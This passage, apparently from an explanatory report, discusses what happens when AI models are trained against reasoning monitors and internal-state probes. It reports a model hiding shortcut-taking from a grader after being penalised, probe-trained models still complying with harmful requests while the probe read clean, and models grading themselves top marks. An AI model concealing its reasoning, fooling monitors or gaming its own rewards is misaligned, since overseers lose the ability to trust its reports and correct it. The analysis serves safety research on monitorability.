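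In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from the grader, the model wrote about shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This suggests that the penalty caused the decline, although only two runs were compared. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Training a model against a monitor that reads its hidden states may also degrade the monitor. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found this in some of the experiments in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*.

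### Auditing a model or training it

When developers use a probe only to audit a finished model, the model hasn't been trained to get good readings from it, so the readings remain separate evidence about the model's behaviour. The probe can still be wrong, but no more often than it was in testing, as long as the model and its tasks stay similar.

This separation can weaken gradually. Suppose an audit misses a problem 20% of the time, and a developer retrains the model after each failed audit without fixing the problem. If the audit's errors are independent, the chance that a faulty model passes within five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A similar selection occurs when developers train the next model only on answers that pass a monitor. Both practices favour models or answers on which the probe is wrong, even though neither uses the probe's score as a reward.

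Using the signal in training can discourage a behaviour instead of only reporting it, and can be far cheaper than using a strong grader. Prasad and colleagues used probes in their training against false claims. They estimated that using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search as the grader would have cost about $344,000 for the first 300 steps.

But after such training, a low reading may mean either that the model has stopped the behaviour or that the probe has stopped detecting it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) calls the practice debated and reports evidence on both sides. In some experiments, models continued to comply with harmful requests even though they fully satisfied the training objective. In others, training made the models safer and more honest, and new probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty afterwards. The training also often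 led the models to give empty or garbled answers to harmful requests instead of refusing them, because the probe penalised harmful content without defining a good response.

The case for keeping the signal out of the reward is particularly strong when the signal is a forecast of success. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its text is confident but its internal estimate of success is low. The model could avoid the penalty by writing less confidently, as the developer wants, or by raising the estimate without improving the answer, much as models rewarded according to their own grades learned to give themselves top marks. Either change would remove the mismatch, so the developer would need to check the answers to find out which had happened.
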